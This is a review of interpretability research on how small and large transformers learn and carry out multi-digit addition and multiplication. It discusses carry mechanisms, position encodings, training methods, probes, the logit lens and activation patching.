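The description of Zarechnev's model mentions finding carries both from the digits already written and by looking ahead, so it is not clear which method the model uses. A newer one-layer model with five weights relies on the written digits alone. *Infinity Machine* (2026) reports that an AI research agent designed this model in eight minutes and that it also got all 10,010 sums right. Another entry, with weights set by hand, uses attention that gives each position a tenth of its neighbour's weight, the same proportions as in the carry potential. It runs in 64-bit precision, which keeps many more digits than the 16-bit formats language models commonly use.

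Starting with the units does not always make addition easier to learn. *Shattered Compositionality* reports that small models learned faster with the usual digit order than with the reverse. It also found that they learn the higher digits of a sum before the lower ones. These models had six layers and added four numbers of up to three digits.

The explanation is that the first digit of each number is correlated with the first digit of the sum, but no single input digit is correlated with any of the lower answer digits. The digits in a column help predict the answer digit below them only once the model can estimate the carry that the column passes on. To test this, the researchers replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The model then also failed to learn the other three digits. Long chains of carries cannot occur in numbers this short, so the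 experiment provides little evidence about the advantage of writing the units first in long sums.

### Padding and positions

To add two numbers, a model has to match the digits that belong in the same column. Small models often learn to do this only for numbers of the lengths they were trained on. Kruthoff's models reached 10–15% accuracy on six-digit sums after training on three-digit ones. When the training set also included 100 six-digit sums, the models became almost perfect at them.

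One cause is the way transformers mark positions. Attention by itself ignores token order, so the model needs information about each token's position. In the simplest scheme, each position has its own learned vector. If the training texts have at most 20 tokens, the vector for position 21 is never trained. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) proves under certain assumptions that attention then has no systematic preference for the correct token among the untrained positions, so it can find that token only by chance. Using random position numbers during training avoids this because the higher positions get trained too.

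McLeish, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Do Arithmetic with the Right Embeddings*, built a position code for numbers on this idea, which they called Abacus embeddings. It counts from the start of each number instead of from the start of the text. Since their models read and write the units first, all units digits share one position vector, all tens digits share the next, and so on:

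| Text (units first) | 7 | 4 | 3 | + | 1 | 3 | 2 | = | 8 | 7 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| Abacus position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

During training, the count starts at a random value between 1 and 100, so a 20-digit number can occupy any 20 consecutive positions up to about 120. The model learns to use all of these positions.

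After training on numbers of up to 20 digits, standard 16-layer models with Abacus embeddings averaged 92.9% accuracy on longer sums of up to 100 digits. The best version, which also ran some of its layers more than once, reached 99.1%. The models worked on numbers of up to 120 digits, six times the training length, while earlier methods had reached 2.5 times. A model trained on both addition and subtraction also worked on much longer numbers. These results suggest that small transformers had done poorly on long sums mostly because they could not line up the digits. Misaligned digits were also one of the two main errors that Bie and colleagues found in commercial models. McLeish and colleagues did not test their method on ordinary text.

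Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, found an obstacle besides alignment in a tiny one-layer model. Shintani trained the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, in the form 49+07=056, and it got 92% of them right. When the same sums were written with an extra zero, as in 049+007=0056, accuracy fell to 0.08%. The training data already included every combination of two digits and an incoming carry, so the longer sums required no new rule of addition.

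Other position codes, including a simplified version of Abacus, did not solve the problem. But this was not a fair test of Abacus, because the model that used it got only 43% of the original two-digit sums right. Training on both padded and unpadded sums raised accuracy on the padded ones to 44%, but the model still failed on true three-digit sums such as 241 + 320.

The hundreds digit of every answer in training had been 0 or 1, so the model had learned to treat it as a sign of a carry. Extra examples corrected this, but the model then often wrote the right upper digits followed by the wrong lower ones. After further training on combinations of upper and lower digits, it solved 54–70% of three-digit sums, depending on the type of carry.

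### Comparison with large models

Kruthoff looked for the same steps in Llemma 7B, a 32-layer language model trained on mathematical texts, which got 87% of four-digit sums right. Two attention heads, in layers 13 and 15 (relative depth 0.41 and 0.47), linked the matching digits much as the small models do. Removing both reduced accuracy to 30%. From about layer 15, the model's vectors separated columns that add up to 10 or more from the rest. Later layers regrouped them by whether a digit needs a carry, most visibly in layer 25 (0.78) for the third digit. The order is the same as in the small models, but the evidence is weaker because Kruthoff saw the regrouping in plots of the vectors and did not test whether the answer depends on it.

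The errors of large models suggest that they use neither the one-layer rule of Quirke and Barez nor the three-state method of their later team. The one-layer rule fails only when a carry passes through more than one nine, and the three-state method never fails, but Bie and colleagues found that commercial models risked an error at every borderline carry. Training data is one likely reason for the difference. Quirke and colleagues enriched 60% of their examples with difficult cases such as long chains of nines, which are rare among random sums and probably in ordinary text too. The team does not claim that large language models add in the same way.

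Models with two or three layers show that a transformer can add without middle layers in the usual sense. The two-layer models begin the calculation in the first layer and finish it in the last, with no layers set aside for taking in the problem or preparing the output. Larger models may perform the steps in the same order. A model that uses this method has to compute the column sums before it can resolve a chain of carries, so the sums should appear in earlier layers. In Qwen3-4B, however, Wen and colleagues could read the column sum and the carry from about the same layer.

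## Small transformers trained to multiply

A small transformer with two layers can add five-digit numbers almost without error. But a two-layer model trained only on four-digit multiplication problems and their answers gets about 1% of the products right, and a 12-layer model does no better. The same two-layer design can reach 100% when trained differently. By comparing the successful two-layer model with the failing one, researchers have found what the failing one doesn't learn.

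### The product-digit formula

Number the decimal places from the right, starting with 0, and let aᵢ and bⱼ be the digits of the two numbers. The column sum for place k adds up all digit products that belong there:

sₖ = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all pairs with i + j = k

The rest works as in column addition. Adding the incoming carry cₖ gives the running sum, whose last digit goes into the answer while the rest becomes the next carry:

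product digit = (sₖ + cₖ) mod 10

For 68 × 57 = 3,876, the values are:

| | Thousands | Hundreds | Tens | Units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit products | none | 6 × 5 | 6 × 7 and 8 × 5 | 8 × 7 |
| Column sum | 0 | 30 | 82 | 56 |
| Incoming carry | 3 | 8 | 5 | 0 |
| Running sum | 3 | 38 | 87 | 56 |
| Product digit | 3 | 8 | 7 | 6 |

In 68 × 57 = 3,876, the units digit of the product depends only on the units digits of the two inputs. The thousands digit can depend on all four input digits, but a rough estimate usually gets it right, because a number in the sixties times a number in the fifties lies between 3,000 and 4,071. The two middle digits have no such shortcut. Raising any one of the four input digits by 1 changes both middle digits: 69 × 57 = 3,933, 78 × 57 = 4,446, 68 × 58 = 3,944 and 68 × 67 = 4,556.

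When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the columns contain 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0 digit products, counting from the units. The thousands digit depends on the four products in its own column and on a carry determined by the six products in the lower columns.

*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a one-layer model got each digit of the product right when multiplying five-digit numbers. Guessing would get a digit right 10% of the time.

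| Place in the answer | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any second number | 91% | 40% | 13% | 11% | 10% | 10% | 11% | 12% | 33% | 100% |
| Second number like 70,003 | 99% | 97% | 95% | 85% | 40% | 29% | 96% | 96% | 100% | 100% |

Multiplying by 70,003 means multiplying by 3 and by 70,000, then adding the two products. The products overlap only in places 4 and 5, and the model's accuracy dropped sharply in exactly those places. The model could therefore handle single rows of a long multiplication but failed where it had to add rows together.

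### Where ordinary training gets stuck

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a model with two layers and four attention heads on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. The model read and wrote each number with the lowest digit first. It got about 81% of individual digits right, but its whole-answer accuracy levelled off at about 1% after 13 passes through the data and had not improved after 60. A model with 12 layers and eight heads scored about the same on both measures.

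Bai and colleagues tracked the loss for each digit of the answer separately. The units, the tens and the highest digit improved almost at once, and the hundreds digit followed later. The digits from the thousands to the millions never improved, even when they were the only remaining source of error and training was adjusting the weights almost entirely to reduce it. The researchers describe this as a local optimum, a state that small changes to the weights cannot improve.

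They also replaced one input digit at a time in 1,000 problems and recorded how the scores for each answer digit changed. In the failed model, the lower input digits did not affect the middle digits of the answer as they should.

Ordinary training sometimes does better than this. In *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) fine-tuned the 12-layer GPT-2 Small on ten times as many four-digit products, and it got 29% right. They also quote 95% for MathGLM, a two-billion-weight model built for arithmetic. But on five-digit products, GPT-2 Small got only 1% right.

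### Removing written steps during training

Deng and colleagues found a way to train the same GPT-2 Small to answer directly. For 12 × 34, the model first learns to write the partial results 48 and 360 before the answer, 408. The researchers then delete the first token of these partial results from the training examples and train the model further. They repeat this with each next token until only the problem and the answer remain.

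| Digits in each number | Ordinary training | Gradual removal of written steps |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 95% |
| 7 | 0% | 95% |
| 9 | 0% | 99% |

The steps have to be removed gradually. Removing 16 tokens per pass through the data worked less well than removing eight. The model could not multiply 11-digit numbers with all of the working removed, but it got more than 70% right when it kept some.

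An earlier method trained a model to imitate the internal vectors of another model that wrote out its steps. With this method, the 12-layer GPT-2 Small reached 97% accuracy on four-digit products but only 10% on five-digit products, where the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium reached 96%. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) suggested that the method might need enough layers for the intermediate calculations. But GPT-2 Small later reached 95% on five digits, so its 12 layers were enough.

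Bai and colleagues applied gradual removal to their two-layer model, which got all 1,000 test problems right after 13 passes through the data. The model that failed under ordinary training had the same architecture and differed only in its training. *Why can’t powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, a University of Chicago article about the study, nevertheless attributes that failure to the lack of "an architecture that can store and retrieve intermediate information".

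### How two layers divide the work

In the successful model, the first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the results at earlier token positions, and the second layer fetches the ones it needs. Take the hundreds digit of 8,331 × 5,015 = 41,779,965. These are some of the places where the first layer's heads bring the relevant digits together:

| Token position | Digits combined there | Product |
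|---|---|---|
| Units digit of the second number | hundreds 3 and units 5 | 15 |
| Hundreds digit of the second number | tens 3 and tens 1 | 3 |
| Hundreds digit of the second number | units 1 and hundreds 0 | 0 |
| First written digit of the answer | tens 3 and units 5 | 15 |
| First written digit of the answer | units 1 and tens 1 | 1 |

The first three products belong to the hundreds column and add up to 18. The other two add up to 16 in the tens column, which gives a carry of 1. The running sum is 19, so the hundreds digit is 9. When the model is about to write this digit, attention heads in the second layer attend back to all three positions in the table. The model processes the digits of the problem first, so it can store products before it writes anything.

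Bai and colleagues inferred this scheme from attention patterns averaged over 1,000 problems. The patterns show which positions the heads attend to, but the researchers did not remove the stored products to check whether the answer depends on them.

A linear probe gives separate evidence. Applied between the second layer's attention and MLP, it estimated the running sum for the middle digits much more accurately in the successful model than in the failed one.

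The first layer doesn't store the number 15 as such. When a head divides its attention between two digits, its output is a weighted sum of their vectors:

output = α × (vector for the first digit) + (1 − α) × (vector for the second digit)

The set of all such sums is called a Minkowski sum. When Bai and colleagues plotted the outputs, they saw clusters for the values of one digit. Within each cluster, the values of the other digit formed a smaller copy of the overall pattern. An individual sum can identify the pair 3 and 5, but the model still has to compute their product, 15. The MLPs probably do this, although the experiments don't isolate this step.

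In the final vectors, just before the output, the ten digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon and the odd digits the other, with digits that differ by 5 at matching corners. This arrangement is a form of Fourier features, with periods of 2, 5 and 10. Six wave terms, including a constant, explained 99% of the variation between digits in the final vectors and 84% in the input vectors. Six terms would explain about 56% of the variation even in ten random points, so the 99% result is much stronger evidence than the 84% result. The failed model's final vectors showed no obvious pattern.

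### Training on the running sum

If the failed model lacked the running sum, teaching it that number should help. Bai and colleagues attached a linear regression to two attention heads in the second layer and trained the model to reduce two errors at once:

total loss = loss on the answer digits + λ × squared error in the running sums

Here λ sets the weight of the second part. With this addition, a two-layer model reached 99% accuracy without seeing written steps. It learned the outer digits first, then the inner ones, ending with the hundred thousands digit. It again combined pairs of digits in the first layer, but also developed a second-layer head that attends to all the necessary digits at once.

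The result supports the diagnosis, because the extra signal was about the quantity that the failed model did not represent. But this remedy is rarely possible outside arithmetic, because someone has to know the right intermediate value and calculate it for every training example.

### Spaces between digits and the carry ring

Changing how the problem is written can have almost as large an effect. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained a six-layer model on a million four-digit products, written with the highest digit first. Without spaces, it got 1% right. With a space token between the digits, it got 89%, 80% and 78% right in three runs. They ran the version without spaces only once, but ordinary variation between runs is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

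The spaces add token positions but no layers. Without spaces, the vector at one digit has to represent that digit and also predict the next, whereas with spaces, the vector at the space before an answer digit only has to predict that digit. Satariyan and colleagues consider this a plausible explanation for why the spaces help, but the spaces may also help by allowing more calculation or by making the columns easier to line up.

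At the space before the thousands digit, the model's vectors form a ring, and a vector's position around the ring corresponds to the incoming carry, which ranges from 0 to 30. By the last layer, the vectors are instead grouped by the digit the model is about to write.

To test whether the model uses the ring, the researchers took pairs of problems with the same or nearly the same column sum but a carry of 10 in one and 5 in the other. They copied the vector at this space from the second problem into the first. The answer digit changed to match the new carry in 46%, 67% and 84% of cases after blocks 2, 3 and 4 (the third, fourth and fifth of the six layers). When the carries differed by other amounts, the digit shifted correctly in at least 95% of cases. Because the column sums matched, the vector could contain the running sum rather than the carry.

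The carry for the ten thousands digit, however, first appears at the space before the next higher digit, which needs the same information. It appears at the space before the ten thousands digit only in later layers, so a researcher who patched only that expected position would have missed it in the earlier ones.

Nearly all the remaining errors were off by one, as in Qwen3-4B's additions. But in Qwen3.5-2B's products, most wrong tens digits had the right parity, so they were not off by one. A language model therefore may not multiply the way a model trained only on multiplication does.

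### Subtasks and their order

To find out what a model learns first, Qiu and colleagues used the simpler task of multiplying a five-digit number by a single digit. A one-layer model first learned to multiply two digits without a carry. It later learned to use an incoming carry, and finally to handle columns that both receive a carry and pass one on.

When the model had three attention heads, each specialized in one part of the task. The table shows the loss after the researchers replaced one head's output with its average value.

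| Head replaced | Multiplying two digits | Finding the carry | Passing a carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Head 0 | 0.315 | 7.846 | 0.784 |
| Head 1 | 0.632 | 0.979 | 6.161 |
| Head 2 | 5.552 | 1.258 | 1.116 |

Qiu and colleagues compare this order to that of people, who learn easy subtasks before hard ones. *Shattered Compositionality*, however, describes a six-layer model that multiplied numbers of up to 40 digits by a single digit and learned the units digit and the highest digits of the product early, then the digits in between. A person works from the units upwards. Both learning orders would follow if a model first learns whatever it can predict from the fewest input digits.

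### What extra layers add

More layers do help when the training lets the model use them. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, varied the depth of models that multiply five-digit numbers:

| Layers | Highest digit first | Lowest digit first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 2 | 0.0% | 33.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 97.4% |
| 8 | 64.9% | 99.6% |
| 12 | 79.1% | 99.9% |

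These models probably also trained on extra easy problems, in which all but one digit of the second number is fixed at zero. The paper gives the same 64.9% for a deeper model trained with such problems, but only 1.6% for one trained without them. The team's 2026 paper lists 79.1% as the effect of depth alone, which probably overstates depth's effect.

The format of the numbers matters as much as the depth of the model. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic*, Shen, Bubeck and colleagues (2023) trained a 12-layer model on 300,000 products of numbers with up to five digits. In the basic format, it got 8% of four-digit products right. Reversing the digits of the answer raised this to 28%, padding all numbers with zeros to the same length raised it to 73%, and doing both raised it to 100%. In a separate run on longer numbers, both changes together gave at least 99% accuracy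 up to 12 digits and 84% at 15.

Failure alone is therefore poor evidence that a model has too few layers. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer model that wrote out partial products but then had to add as many as nine of them in one step. For 983 × 43, it correctly wrote 36,000 for 900 × 40 but gave a final answer of 43,992 instead of 42,269. It got no multi-digit multiplication right. The paper concludes that six layers cannot represent such a sum. However, Satariyan and colleagues' six-layer model could combine as many as 16 products of single digits, so a problem with the training is at least as likely an explanation.

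*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (Wei, 2026) rejects the idea that multiplication is hard because distant digits depend on each other. Wei arranged all the bit products of two binary numbers in a grid and trained a network with 321 weights to update each cell from its neighbours. After training on numbers of up to 6 bits, the network got every test right on numbers of up to 4,096 bits. But the grid already contains every bit product in a suitable place, which is much of what Bai and colleagues' first layer had to learn, and the network was shown the correct result of each update during training. It also needed 4,106 successive updates for the longest numbers, far more than the number of layers in a transformer. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so it does not require that many successive steps.

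For four- and five-digit products, the experiments suggest that training is the main obstacle. The 12-layer model of Bai and colleagues had six times as many layers as a successful model needed, but it did not learn to use them with ordinary training.

### Middle digits are not middle layers

The middle digits are positions in the answer and do not correspond to the network's middle layers. The model runs a forward pass through all its layers for each digit it writes, so the middle layers are no more tied to the thousands digit than to the units digit. Bai and colleagues report that the middle digits, which are the hardest columns of the problem, never improve in their 12-layer model, even though it has middle layers. Their successful two-layer model has no middle layers and gets these digits right.

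Hard columns can still require more layers. In Satariyan and colleagues' six-layer model, patching the carry for the tens digit or the highest digit reached its full effect by block 1, the second layer. For the five digits in between, the effect grew only in later blocks.

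## Reading the calculation layer by layer

Two-layer models have no middle layers. In a large language model, researchers can train the same kind of probe at every layer to see where a carry or a sum first becomes readable. Yan did this in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found carries and sums in the middle layers, but the finished answer only near the end.

### From problem to answer in Llama 3

Yan's prompts had the form "Calculate: 66+75 = ", ending in a space. The probes read the vector at that last space, from which the model produces the first answer token. In Llama 3, this token is the complete answer for any sum below 1,000.

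Each probe was a linear classifier for one quantity at one layer. Yan trained it on 80% of the problems, tested it on the other 20%, and repeated this with five random seeds. Some probes classified problems by whether the larger number came first (45 + 23), the smaller came first (23 + 45), or the same number appeared twice (66 + 66). Others predicted whether there was a carry in one column, which of ten neighbouring values (such as 500 to 509) was the exact sum, or what one digit of the sum was. Yan also applied the logit lens to 1,000 three-digit sums and recorded the earliest layer at which the correct token ranked first.

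| Quantity | Layers (of 32) | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|
| Form of the problem, four-digit numbers | Peaks around 14 | 0.44 |
| Carries | Rise from 14, near 100% at 19 | 0.44–0.59 |
| Sum, out of ten neighbouring values | Jumps between 16 and 19 | 0.50–0.59 |
| Separate digits of the sum | Level off after about 28 | 0.88 |
| Correct token first in the logit lens | Between 23 and 31 | 0.72–0.97 |

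The range in the last row comes from Yan's preprint. In the published version, about six problems in 1,000 took until layer 32, and the most common layer was 29, with 22% of problems.

Yan describes the calculation as four stages: the model represents the structure of the problem, then the carries and sums, then the digits of the result, and finally the output. The carry probes were most accurate around layers 18 to 20 and somewhat less accurate after that. Yan suggests that later layers partly obscure information the model no longer needs.

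The stages are less separate than this suggests. Telling 45 + 23 from 23 + 45 requires comparing the two numbers, so the first stage already involves more than the layout of the problem. The third stage overlaps with the fourth. By layer 28, where the accuracy of the digit probes levels off, the logit lens ranked the right token first for more than half of the problems. If the model has the whole answer, it presumably has the digits too, so the digit probes may have been weak. Yan trained and tested them on 1,000 problems, compared with 4,000 for each range of sums.

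The sum probes support this suspicion. All sums from 500 to 509 begin with 50, so they differ only in the units digit. A probe could tell them apart almost perfectly from layer 19, about nine layers before the results for the units digit levelled off in the other test.

### Partial agreement from other models

Yan repeated the experiments on Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and AceMath-7B-Instruct, and concluded that the stages occur in largely the same order but at different layers. But the sum test worked well only in Llama. The charted accuracy is 1.00 for every range of sums in Llama, 0.62–0.82 in Mistral, 0.52–0.85 in AceMath and 0.20–0.37 in Qwen2.5-Math, compared with 0.10 for guessing. It is unclear from the label whether these figures are for the probes or the models' own answers.

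The tokenizer could explain much of the gap. Mistral and Qwen write one digit at a time, as does AceMath, which is built on Qwen. To begin the answer 503, these models only have to produce the 5. All ten sums in the range start with 5, so the models don't need to work out the last digit yet.

The logit lens results also differed between models. In Mistral, the right token first ranked highest in one of two layers for about 94% of the problems. In Qwen2.5-Math and AceMath, this happened in a single layer for all 1,000 problems, and in Llama it was spread over ten layers.

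Yan chose Llama as the main subject because its probe results were the clearest, even though Qwen2.5-Math and AceMath were better at adding. The four stages therefore come from the model that shows them best. In Qwen3-4B, Wen and colleagues found that column sums and carries became readable together rather than in sequence, and at a greater relative depth than in Llama.

Yan also tested whether a probe for the hundreds digit, trained on addition, would work on other operations. In the published version, its accuracy peaked near 90% on subtraction and 80% on multiplication. In the preprint, its accuracy was 60–70% on subtraction and over 80% on multiplication. The operations seem to share part of their representation of results, but the ranking of subtraction and multiplication is unreliable.

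### A late answer in GPT-NeoX-20B

In *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026) reach a different conclusion about where the answer arises. They studied GPT-NeoX-20B, a 44-layer model, with prompts such as "Please calculate 306 + 136 =". All numbers were at most 520, so each was a single token. The model got 97% of the sums right when no number exceeded 99, and 79% of those with larger numbers.

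They applied the logit lens twice in every layer, once after attention and once after the MLP. After the MLPs, number tokens became noticeably more likely around layer 9 (relative depth 0.20), which may be where the model detects that the task is numerical. For the larger sums, the correct answer began to rank high only around layers 35 to 40 (0.80–0.91), and no number ranked first until the final layer, 44. For the smaller sums, the answer began to appear at layer 26 (0.59) and ranked first by about layers 32 to 34.

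Attention and the MLP, the two parts of each layer, behaved differently. After attention in layers 9, 12, 14 and 21, the lens assigned 87% to 99% of the probability to numbers. The first input number was the top token after attention in at least one layer in 49% of the problems, and the second was in 45%. Neither number appeared among the top tokens after an MLP. Baeumel and colleagues conclude that attention brings in the numbers and the MLPs build the result.

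They did not find this division between layers in GPT-2 XL, which got 8% of the small sums right and none of the large ones. They suggest that the division is crucial for arithmetic, but comparing two models can't establish this. GPT-2 XL is also much smaller, and its layers may lack the division because it never learned to add. The version of GPT-2 XL that Zhou and colleagues trained on addition would be a better test.

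In 64% of the problems, when the lens showed one input number, it did not show the other. Baeumel and colleagues propose that the model treats one number as the argument of a function and gradually transforms the other into the result. But the model needs both numbers to add them, so the number not shown must be present in a form that the lens does not show.

Their interchange interventions, a kind of activation patching, give more direct evidence of when information arrives. While the model worked on 78 + 62, they replaced the output of one attention layer at the final position with its output for 78 + 93 or 78 − 62. The replacements had the largest effects (0.27–0.43) in layers 12 to 19. Using the layer 14 output from 78 − 62 reduced the probability of the correct answer, 140, by more than 30%.

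For the larger sums, however, the lens did not reliably show a plus sign until layer 37 (0.84). Information about the operation therefore affected the answer at least 23 layers before the lens reliably showed it.

### Readable and output-ready

A linear probe and the logit lens both turn a layer's vector h into scores for the possible answers c, but they use different weights:

probe: score(c) = w_c · h + b_c

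logit lens: score(c) = u_c · h

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. Researchers fit the weights w_c and b_c to each layer separately. The weights u_c belong to the model's own output step, which normally receives only the vector from the last layer. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

Suppose layer 19 stores the answer 578 in a direction that the output step does not use. Then u_c · h is zero for the token 578, so the lens does not show the answer, but a probe can be trained to read it perfectly from that direction. Later layers still have to move the answer into a direction that raises the score of 578 before the model can output it.

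This explains most of the apparent disagreement between the two studies. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the probes could identify sums at a relative depth of 0.59, while the lens found the right token between 0.72 and 0.97. Baeumel and colleagues used only the lens, so their late result in GPT-NeoX-20B should be compared with Yan's lens result, which is also late. A late lens result doesn't show that the last layers do the adding. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that most of the late MLPs in GPT-J convert a sum that the middle layers have already built.

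Ranking first is also a strict standard, because the correct number has to outrank every other token in the vocabulary. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the right answer was a strong candidate by layer 40, but tokens that were not numbers still ranked above it. The averages for larger sums also include the 21% that the model got wrong, which makes the correct answer appear later than it would if only the successful sums were counted.

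Models can still make mistakes when converting a result to output. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that this is why GPT-J's answers are sometimes off by 10. A model could therefore calculate correctly in its middle layers and still give the wrong answer.

A method called the tuned lens could narrow the gap. It adds a trained translation for each layer before the output step (*Why Linear Interpretability Works*, 2026). Neither Yan nor Baeumel and colleagues used it.

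A probe can also miss information if it is designed for a different shape than the one the model uses to represent that information. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) reports that a linear probe could not read the first digit of the answer at any layer of Gemma 2B IT, while a circular probe reached about 92% accuracy in the last four or five of the model's 26 layers.

### What a probe can work out by itself

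A probe's success may also come from its own calculation. Suppose the vector at the last position contains the units digits of both numbers, stored as sizes along two directions. A linear probe can add the two values and subtract 9.5:

7 + 8 − 9.5 = 5.5 (positive, so there is a carry)

4 + 5 − 9.5 = −0.5 (negative, so there is none)

This probe would detect every carry from the units column even if the model never computed one. A carry from the hundreds column is even easier to detect, because it occurs exactly when the sum reaches 1,000, which can usually be determined from the rough sizes of the two numbers. The rise in carry accuracy between layers 14 and 19 of Llama could therefore show where attention copies information about the numbers to the probed position, rather than where the model computes carries. Probes for the input digits at the same position would help to distinguish these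 explanations. If the digits became readable well before the carries, the arrival of the numbers alone could not explain the rise. Yan's experiments do not include such probes.

The jump in the sum probes is better evidence that the model itself has calculated something. If the model stores numbers on circles, finding the last digit of a sum requires multiplying sines and cosines, which a linear probe cannot do. But each probe covers a narrow range of sums. A probe that picks 503 from the sums between 500 and 509 only has to identify the last digit, so its success does not prove that the complete sum is present at layer 19. One probe for all sums from 500 to 999 would be a harder test.

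As precautions, Yan used linear probes, which are limited in what they can calculate, tested them on problems that did not occur in training, and removed near-duplicates. Yan does not report training the same probe on shuffled labels, a common check of how much a probe can memorize. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Structure-Aware Numerical Reasoning in LLaMA 3.1 8B* (2026) used another control, comparing different token positions to check that a probe was not relying on general information about the numbers in the prompt.

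Even if the model did compute a value, it may not use it to produce its answer. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) gives an example from small models that process nested brackets. Probes could read three quantities, but removing two of them (the nesting depth and a distance) had almost no effect on performance. Blocking attention to the third, the bracket at the top of the stack, made performance collapse. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites similar evidence that a probe's accuracy on language models need not reflect how important the information is for the task.

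The correct answer can also remain readable when the model writes a wrong one, as in Wen and colleagues' addition problems and the tests in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026). Yan acknowledges that probes and the logit lens cannot establish what the model uses and leaves patching and ablation to later work.

### When the model writes out its steps

When a model writes out its steps, the calculation extends over many forward passes, so the token position matters as well as the layer. In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT* (CoT is short for "chain of thought", another name for written steps), Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) studied short chains of equations such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?". Three worked examples in the prompt showed the models how to write the solution, which gives B = 5 first and then A = 6.

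They trained a probe for every layer and token position on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000. No expression appeared in both sets, so the probes could not succeed by memorizing, for example, that 2 + 3 makes 5.

In all nine models, the value of A became reliably readable only after the model had begun writing. The table shows the best accuracy at any layer and position, with the lowest and highest results among the models.

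| Value | Before the written steps | During the written steps |
|---|---|---|
| B (one addition) | 28.9–67.4% | 95.4–100% |
| A (two additions) | 17.8–26.0% | 93.2–100% |

Five of the nine models had the same score for A before the written steps, 17.8%, which suggests that the probes found nothing there and always predicted the most common digit. When the researchers added an equation for C that the answer didn't depend on, C never became reliably readable, so the models may skip calculations they don't need.

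Patching supported this interpretation. In Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers replaced the vectors for one equation, four layers at a time, with those from another problem. Replacing vectors in the written steps could change the final answer, but replacing those in the original problem had little effect. When the model wrote "A = 1 + 5", the 5 depended on the "B = 5" it had just written and hardly at all on the earlier "B = 2 + 3", so the model seems to have copied the written result without adding 2 and 3 again.

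These problems contain only single-digit values and no carries. In ordinary column addition, the model may have the answer before it writes any steps. Dalton tested two versions of Olmo-3-7B on 100 sums of two- or four-digit numbers. When they had to answer immediately, one version got 99% right and the other 98%. When Dalton gave them the first two-thirds of a written solution and then asked for the answer, they got only 17–22% right. With the complete working, they got 89–96% right.

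The models may still have had the answer in between, since, as Dalton points out, an unfinished solution may lead a model to write an intermediate result when asked for the final one. But the written steps clearly influenced the output. In ten cases, one version's working ended in a wrong answer even though both versions could solve the problem directly. Given this working, that version repeated the wrong answer all ten times, and the other version, which had more training, repeated it seven times.

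In another experiment, Dalton prevented the models from attending to particular written statements. Hiding a statement that used a carry, such as "5 + 1 (carry) = 6", did about as much harm as hiding a random one. When Dalton also hid the statement just before it, which computed the carry, the fully trained version's accuracy fell from 92.9% to 53.6%. Hiding two random statements reduced it to 78.6%. The model can apparently recover a carry if some of the nearby text remains visible. But hiding both statements also changed digits in other columns, so the lost carry may not explain the whole drop.

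At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, Dalton's probes detected incoming carries about equally well from the first layer to the last, without the rise in the middle layers that Yan found. Their accuracy averaged 71–74%, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common case. Two-thirds of the way through the working, accuracy was only 57–61%. Pushing the vectors along the carry direction at layers 16 and 24 changed the answer no more than pushing them in random directions.

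Dalton trained these probes on at most 192 problems, while each vector has 4,096 values, so the probes may have missed carries that better ones would find. The flat curve is therefore weak evidence against Yan's result, but it also leaves the rise between layers 14 and 19 unconfirmed in Olmo.

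## Patching experiments: where the calculation happens

Probes can read sums from the middle layers of Llama 3, but this doesn't show that the answer depends on what is stored there. Activation patching can test whether it does.

### One patch, step by step

A researcher runs the model on 261 + 512, which equals 773, and records the vector at the last position after layer 20. The researcher then runs the model on 347 + 231, which equals 578, but after layer 20 replaces the vector at the last position with the recorded one. The remaining layers then run on this mix, in which the vectors at all other positions still come from 347 + 231.

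If the model answers 578, the later layers must still be getting the problem from the other positions. If it answers 773, the copied vector contained everything those layers needed.

Yan (2026), in *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, ran this test after every layer of Llama-3-8B, using sums with a three-digit answer. Yan also tried the reverse, copying the vectors at all positions except the last. The table shows how often the model's answer changed to the other problem's answer.

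| Patch made after layer | Last position copied | All other positions copied |
|---|---|---|
| 16 or earlier | 0% | about 99% |
| 17 to 32 | 100% | about 0% |

Control over the answer therefore passes to the last position at layer 17, a relative depth of 0.53. Yan found the same boundary by switching off attention. Accuracy fell to about 0% when attention was off from layer 17 onwards, but stayed at 99.9% or higher when it was off from layer 18 onwards. The last 15 layers can therefore complete the calculation using the last position alone.

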